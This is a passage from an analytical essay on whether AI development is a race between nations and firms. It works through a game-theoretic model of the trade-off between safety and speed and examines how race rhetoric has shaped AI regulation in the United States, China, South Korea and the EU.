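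Aschenbrenner uses the same danger to argue for racing. He says a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to make its AI safe, and can then negotiate rules with the others from a position of strength. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that this kind of argument assumes racing remains the best choice even after rivals react to it. If racing makes the follower speed up too, the leader may end up with no more spare time than before and a more determined opponent.

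### A model of the trade between safety and speed

A mathematical model can show when a lead makes developers more careful and when an extra contestant makes them less careful. The best known, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), assumes a decisive prize, so it can show what would follow if AI development were a race, but not whether it is one.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

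A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Differences in capability usually decide the winner when µ is large, but when it is small, a team can overtake nearly everyone by dropping its precautions.

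Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But it also runs an extra risk ε of disaster whenever it wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

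s = µ / (e × n)

as long as this is below 1. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Three teams choose s = 1/3, and the chance rises to 67 percent. The temptation to cut corners, e/µ, is the same in both cases, but each of three teams expects to win less often, so its own carelessness is less likely to be the cause of a disaster.

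Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The best team wins, but it has to be careful not to be too careful. If its lead over the second team is Δ, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety of s − Δ. Doing so is worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The leader is therefore secure as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

and it chooses the highest safety that this allows, up to 1. A leader with a capability of 0.9 and a rival at 0.6 has a lead of 0.3. At e = 1 it chooses a safety of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. At e = 0.5 it can double its safety to 0.6.

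This result supports half of Aschenbrenner's argument, since a larger lead makes the leader safer. It also shows that reducing hostility can have the same effect without anyone getting further ahead.

### When more teams raise the danger

The model has a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses

s = x / (e × (n − 1) + 1)

again up to a limit of 1. Weaker teams take more risks, because only a gamble gives them much chance. People seem to behave similarly, to judge by the title finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

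The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster at e = 0.5:

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Three teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Three teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

When corner-cutting matters a lot (µ = 1), adding a third team makes things worse in every row. When everyone's capability is known, it also makes things worse at µ = 4, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability when three are drawn at random than when two are.

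The middle row is the exception. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 4, adding a third team reduces the risk by about a third. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak. At this level of enmity, adding a third team lowers the risk once µ exceeds about 2.7. At e = 1, µ would have to exceed about 5.

The numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real developers. The direction of the effects is more useful, but even that depends on the starting assumptions. Adding a third team leaves the risk at zero in the top row at µ = 4, because all the teams are already choosing complete safety.

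Armstrong and colleagues conclude, surprisingly, from comparing the rows that teams are safest when they know least. Even in their model, though, the effect of information depends on what the teams learn. Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 face a 50 percent risk when they know nothing. If they discover that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the leader can take more care and the risk falls to 30 percent. If they discover instead that they are at 0.9 and 0.8, it rises to 90 percent. A clear lead that both teams know about is therefore safer than uncertainty, but information raises the risk on average, because the average lead between two such teams is only one-third. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study the role of information in races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

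Public benchmark rankings provide just this kind of information. By this logic, they do the most harm when they show two leaders almost level.

### Whether the contestants could stop

Developers in the 2013 model choose only how careful to be, but in newer models they can also stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rivals' technology improves, but every advance of the frontier adds to a risk of disaster that all firms share. When that risk is high compared with the profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't properly observe whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each continues, hoping that another will give up first.

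*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. Its model has a "winner's advantage", W, which runs from 0 (the loser suffers nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A country either pauses completely or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

A simple calculation with those two quantities shows why self-interest could favour a pause. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a rival's safe victory 1 − W and a catastrophe 0, and let v be the value of a pause that both countries keep. Assume that the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent whether one country races or both do, and that the two countries are equally likely to win if both race.

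| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | v | 0.85 × (1 − W) |
| Race | 0.85 | 0.85 × (1 − W/2) |

If the rival races, racing is better for any W above zero, but if the rival pauses, pausing is better whenever v is above 0.85. A government that values the present state of the world that highly doesn't want to cheat, but it has to be confident that the other side isn't cheating. If v is below 0.85, each government would rather race whatever the other does, and only an agreement with penalties could stop them. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how much better a safe victory would be than the world as it is.

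### Whether a newcomer counts as a team

In the version of the 2013 model without information, a small Korean start-up has the same chance of winning as OpenAI. The result that a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent assumes that the third team is equal to the other two, so it would be a mistake to apply it to South Korea.

The version in which capabilities are known is closer to the facts. A team gains at most 1 by dropping all its precautions, so a team more than 1 behind the leader can't win even if it does so. Suppose the leader has a capability of 3, the second team 2.7 and the newcomer 1.5. The leader would score 2 with complete safety, while the newcomer would score 1.5 with none. Even a newcomer close enough to have a chance wouldn't affect the result while it was third, since the leader's safety depends only on its lead over second place.

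Real developers have no capability scores on this scale. Still, it is hard to believe that any team left in South Korea's contest could overtake Anthropic by skipping safety tests, and the Apertus team isn't trying to overtake anyone. Under the model's rules, neither the South Korean teams nor the Apertus team is a contestant in the race for superintelligence. Mistral isn't one yet either, although it is the strongest developer outside the two leading countries.

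A newcomer can still change the outcome by sharing its work with the other teams. If the newcomer in the example publishes a training method that helps only the second team, and that team gains 0.1, the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. At e = 0.5, the leader then cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 60 percent, even though the newcomer's own position hasn't changed. If the method helps the leader and the second team equally, the risk stays the same, and if it helps the leader more, the risk falls.

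The leaders have access to nearly everything that newcomers publish, but models and methods have mostly moved the other way, from Llama and Qwen to the national projects. A Korean or Swiss discovery could someday narrow the gap between the United States and China, but there is no sign that one has done so yet.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a developer far from first place might release a model that helps criminals, or might build something dangerous later as the necessary computing gets cheaper. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware eventually. They also cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

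With many capable developers, the least cautious one can decide what happens to everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of doing something reckless, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 10 percent for two developers and 40 percent for ten. This is a better reason to worry about the number of newcomers than the race model is. But it applies only to those that can build a dangerous system, which few if any of the national projects can do today.

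Newcomers could catch up much faster if the leaders paused. A pause agreed only between the United States and China would therefore soon create new contestants in South Korea, France or the United Arab Emirates. The leaders would have to either bring these countries into the agreement or control their supply of chips, and a government with a frontier programme would have something to bargain with.

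Countries could also merge their projects before any such agreement. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. A merger among newcomers would not help much if none of them could win, and pooling their chips might create a third serious contestant. The German politician Sergey Lagodinsky's proposal for a shared frontier model would create one if it succeeded and its members then tried to win. If they instead agreed to publish safety tests, admit inspectors and stop whenever the leaders stopped, the project could make a pause easier to maintain.

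Newcomers can contribute to safety research whatever their position. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to have an accident. Rendall and colleagues think the same logic applies to methods for keeping AI under control, since no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. A country that found such a method could share it and expect others to adopt it. In the 2013 model, safety would then slow a team down less, and the team could be careful without giving up its lead. A Swiss or Korean laboratory could develop such a method on a modest open model, but it would need access to a frontier model to test whether the method still worked there.

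## What race framing does to policy debates

Calling AI development a race can change policy whether or not anyone is racing. In 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh identified three dangers. Race talk could itself damage public debate. It could also start a real race, making developers careless and conflict between states more likely. Finally, someone could win the race, which might give one company or government far too much power.

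### What has happened since 2018

Thilo Hagendorff writes in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that talk of a race can by itself lead people to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and remove them from research and development. Chatham House (2023) adds that governments may keep their ethical principles but value them only as a way to get ahead, which would make the principles easy to drop once they slow progress.

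Some testimony suggests that this happens. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one second-hand remark, but it describes harm from the plan's wording, since the plan had not yet changed anything else.

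Race talk also makes cooperation with China politically riskier in the United States. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international rules on AI, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. Even so, the Wall Street Journal reported at about the same time that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge of the American side.

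A real race would be more dangerous, though no crisis has yet tested the warnings about it. Rendall and colleagues fear that, with less time to think in a crisis, a government might let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent, and a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to copy it. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war, especially if one had secretly broken into the other's systems.

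In slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh asked, "What if race is won?" He described AI at the time as many different competitions with changing leaders, but wondered whether a race to AGI could have more than one winner. Under the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, the winner could stop every other AI programme, presumably including those in friendly countries such as South Korea and France. Nobody has such a lead, but allies experienced a mild form of dependence on a winner when the American order of June 2026 suspended all foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

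### The race as an argument against rules

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He finds this belief throughout American politics. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned in that speech that authoritarian governments were using AI for military power and surveillance.

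Companies made similar arguments when the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that state laws could hurt the country's competitiveness and national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove obstacles to rapid deployment, but it also used rivalry with China to argue for more oversight, asking that federal agencies be able to test powerful models quickly.

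Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, at least one for every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. A reason given for every proposal doesn't explain why the company made any particular one. The argument also predates today's models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing on Facebook's misuse of personal data included the claim that breaking up the company would strengthen its Chinese competitors.

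Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such ideas in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and sorted statements into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs that senators then took up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last belief AI nationalism. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, warned the senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthened democracy and open markets.

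Leach coded the hearings alone and gives representative examples but doesn't count how often each belief appears. She says that 21 people testified but elsewhere counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, so industry's share of the witnesses is uncertain. The study shows that senators heard and repeated nationalist arguments, but it doesn't test whether these arguments affected any law. Some participants, however, supported regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models at the first hearing, and the subcommittee's chairman and its senior Republican later published a plan that included licensing. Congress did not enact the plan.

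The language is also common outside Washington. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and members of the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. One of the four dominant ways of talking about AI treats it as a journey on which people race for a prize. Stone thinks companies choose their language deliberately while campaigners for safer AI do not, which would help explain why the campaigners often argue in the industry's terms. However, like Leach, Stone measures what people say and not its effects.

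### Whether the argument changed decisions

A speech that mentions a race shows how someone defended a decision. To show that the argument mattered, one needs a reason to think that the decision would otherwise have been different. Four American cases give different results:

| Decision | How people invoked the race | What else explains the outcome | Likely effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
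| Controls on chip exports to China, October 2022 | Some officials feared that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others | Worry about China's armed forces | Substantial, since people with this fear helped to shape the controls |
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Opponents said that it would "let China take the lead on AI" | The governor objected that it singled out large models regardless of their use | Unclear |
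| Repeal of President Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Trump said that its requirements threatened American leadership | His party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform | Small, at least on the timing |
| Defeat of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Supporters said that state laws would help China win | Senators of both parties defended the states' powers | Too weak to save the ban |

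California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing the bill that warned of a threat from China, apparently expecting this to persuade Californians. The argument may not have persuaded the governor, who gave different reasons for his veto.

Trump's repeal of Biden's order shows how race framing can be used to justify a decision already made. He signed the repeal on the day DeepSeek released R1. His adviser David Sacks then said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same. R1 may have made the repeal easier to defend.

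The chip controls are the strongest case of the four, and they restricted an industry, so Abiri's account of the race as an argument for deregulation is too narrow. Officials can use the race to justify almost any policy, and it is most useful when the policy already has powerful supporters. Military spending fits this pattern. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and services to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to keep up with China, and its request for AI money then rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the technology also improved a great deal in those years, so the request would probably have grown anyway.

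An experiment could isolate the effect of a race message better than these histories can. Researchers would warn one randomly chosen group that China was about to win, give another group no warning, and then ask both about regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studies what kind of regulation people want, using a survey in seven countries and a conjoint experiment, in which people see hypothetical packages of rules with varying features so that researchers can find out which features they prefer. It does not measure how a warning about China would change their minds.

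The survey still casts doubt on the idea that the race has turned the public against regulating AI. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. It did not vary with political ideology. Race talk may have reduced support that was once even higher, or it may mainly influence politicians. Either way, American senators who vote against regulation because of China can't claim that voters are demanding it.

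### The same argument in China

Chinese leaders use similar language. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology leading a new scientific revolution and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. He also warned of unprecedented risks. The government's July 2023 rules for generative AI were much milder than its draft. Abiri reports that the government dropped an unrealistic demand for accuracy and a requirement for every service to obtain a licence in advance. It kept security assessments, algorithm registration and the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

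He suggests that competition with the United States encouraged this, but admits that the evidence is circumstantial because Beijing makes its decisions in private. A government could also drop an accuracy rule simply because no language model could meet it.

The Chinese rules reveal a contradiction in the American argument. Gupta told the senators that China regulates too much, while Cruz said light regulation was the way to beat it. If Chinese developers face more rules than American developers and still score within a few points of them on benchmarks, regulation can't be decisive. It is fair to reply that the Chinese rules mostly control what chatbots tell the public, which may take little time away from training new models. But then the effect on speed depends on the rule, so a politician has to say which rule would lose the race and how.

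Abiri tests the argument in a similar way. Giving up oversight makes strategic sense only if the resulting lead lasts, if rules slow developers down, and if arriving sooner without safeguards makes a country safer. On the first condition, he points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which is good evidence that speed gives only a temporary advantage. But this also complicates his argument, because if a lead lasts only months, a rule that delays the leader by several months could let someone else take first place.

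His claim that good rules often speed up innovation is weaker. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, whose effects on competitiveness are generally small. Pollution standards mainly cost factories money, but safety tests for AI models take time, and people in a hurry want to avoid delay.

### Budgets and rules in the newcomers

Governments of smaller countries have used race language mostly to ask for money. President Lee claimed in a budget speech that a single day's delay would put South Korea a generation behind. By the time the government planned its frontier programme in 2026, the danger of cyberattacks and the country's lack of access to Mythos were better reasons for it than its rank in the race. The programme would probably have found supporters without any talk of a race.

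The wish for a high rank more clearly affected how the ministry spent the money it already had. In August 2026 the ministry based a quarter of the contest's points on the Artificial Analysis index, which consists mostly of tests in English. A ministry that mainly wanted good Korean public services would have had little reason to give that index so much weight.

South Korea's AI regulation is harder to connect to the race. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than a month before R1 appeared. The act requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage risks in sensitive uses such as medicine, hiring and lending. Its first article lists strengthening national competitiveness as a purpose, alongside protecting people's rights and dignity. When the law took effect on 22 January 2026, the science ministry promised to keep regulation to the necessary minimum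 and impose no fines for at least a year.

The law's text includes a competitive aim and its enforcement is lenient, but the two are only loosely connected. The ministry said that companies needed time to prepare, which is a common reason for enforcing a new law leniently. The leniency also does little for the country's position at the frontier. The law's special safety duties for very powerful models begin at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, about 50 times what SK Telecom used for A.X K1. Those duties did not apply to models of that size, so weakening them could not have sped up the companies in the contest. They might apply to the planned frontier model, in which case an argument about falling behind would become relevant.

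The European Union made a larger concession. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July delayed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission stressed competitiveness and declared that Europe should become a global leader in AI. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. The Commission proposed a delay in November, saying that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Late standards would have justified some delay in any case, but worry about Europe's position probably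 made postponing the rules more attractive than hurrying the standards.

Mistral's signature is revealing because the delayed duties mainly concern particular uses of AI, while the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Postponing checks on recruitment software may help Mistral sell its models, but it doesn't help the company train better ones. Officials who speak of leadership in AI tend not to distinguish between these two goals.

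### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026 the pace of development became the subject of debate. Dario Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that a pause in the United States would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match this and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

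Amodei's two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because he opposed a pause by one country alone, while the essay asks several parties to hold back together. Still, people who cite the race as proof that nobody can slow down have to explain why three of the supposed racers said they wanted to slow down.

Trump rejected the idea within two days. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he said, insisting that the United States was leading "China, and all others", as Rendall and colleagues record. He later said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. But on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, his administration announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. This shows that a president can talk of winning and negotiate in the same week. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*,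 had seen little sign of an arms control agreement that June, and the dialogue isn't one, since neither side promised to limit anything.

*Against racing to AGI* only partly answers the objection that restraint fails because others will race on. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race whatever happens. It denies that anyone can be certain, and argues that an opponent is much less likely to race against a country that holds back. The paper can't prove this about Beijing, but people who say that China will never stop can't prove their claim either. Dialogue is useful partly because each side might learn more about the other's intentions.

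The newcomers hardly feature in this dispute. The American statements that Abiri and Transformer collect mostly name China as the rival to beat, though Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, added Russia, and others speak of unnamed adversaries or authoritarian regimes. In 2025 Anthropic warned that authoritarian regimes were courting American AI companies. That description could include the Gulf monarchies, but as places to build data centres rather than as rivals with better models. Trump's "all others" and Bessent's "any nation other than the United States" include South Korea and France without presenting them as a threat.

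That makes sense while the newcomers are so far behind, but less so during a long pause, when they could catch up. Opponents of a proposal for restraint could then point to South Korea's $3.5 billion programme or Mistral's next model, and the race language that ministers use to win budgets would strengthen their case. A government would find it awkward to tell Washington it isn't in a race after telling its own parliament that it is.

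Some American plans give newcomers a role as junior partners. In 2024 Amodei described an "entente" in which allied countries develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing does not include third countries such as Japan, which would have to accept whatever the two governments agree. South Korea, Japan and Singapore endorsed the APEC statement on open-source AI in July, but France, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are not members of APEC. A collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) in Cambridge, whose contributors include former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono, challenges the picture of AI as a zero-sum contest and warns that race framing can be self-fulfilling.

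### What falling behind costs

A country still has reason to care about its position in AI. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* argues that deterrence will depend on a nation's ability to generate computing power and keep an advantage in information. South Korea's lack of access to Mythos is a concrete example, because a power grid is in danger when its attackers have better models than its defenders, whether or not anybody is racing.

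This is a strong reason to pay for chips, defenders and access to the best models, but a weaker reason to relax rules, because untested software does not make a power grid safer. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* uses the language of a race but favours caution. It advises countries like Britain and Canada to leave AGI to the superpowers and use simpler AI in farms, shipyards and hospitals, putting safety first because people will not adopt systems they don't trust.

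Where a rule does delay a developer, one can at least estimate by how much. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and has to spend four weeks testing each model before release. The rule shortens its lead by about a quarter if the rival tests nothing, and not at all if both have to test. Rules on recruitment software don't shorten the lead in either case. A Korean or Swiss developer has no lead, so the same four weeks would leave it about a month further behind. That matters for a model meant to stop the latest cyberattacks, but hardly at all for one that translates letters.
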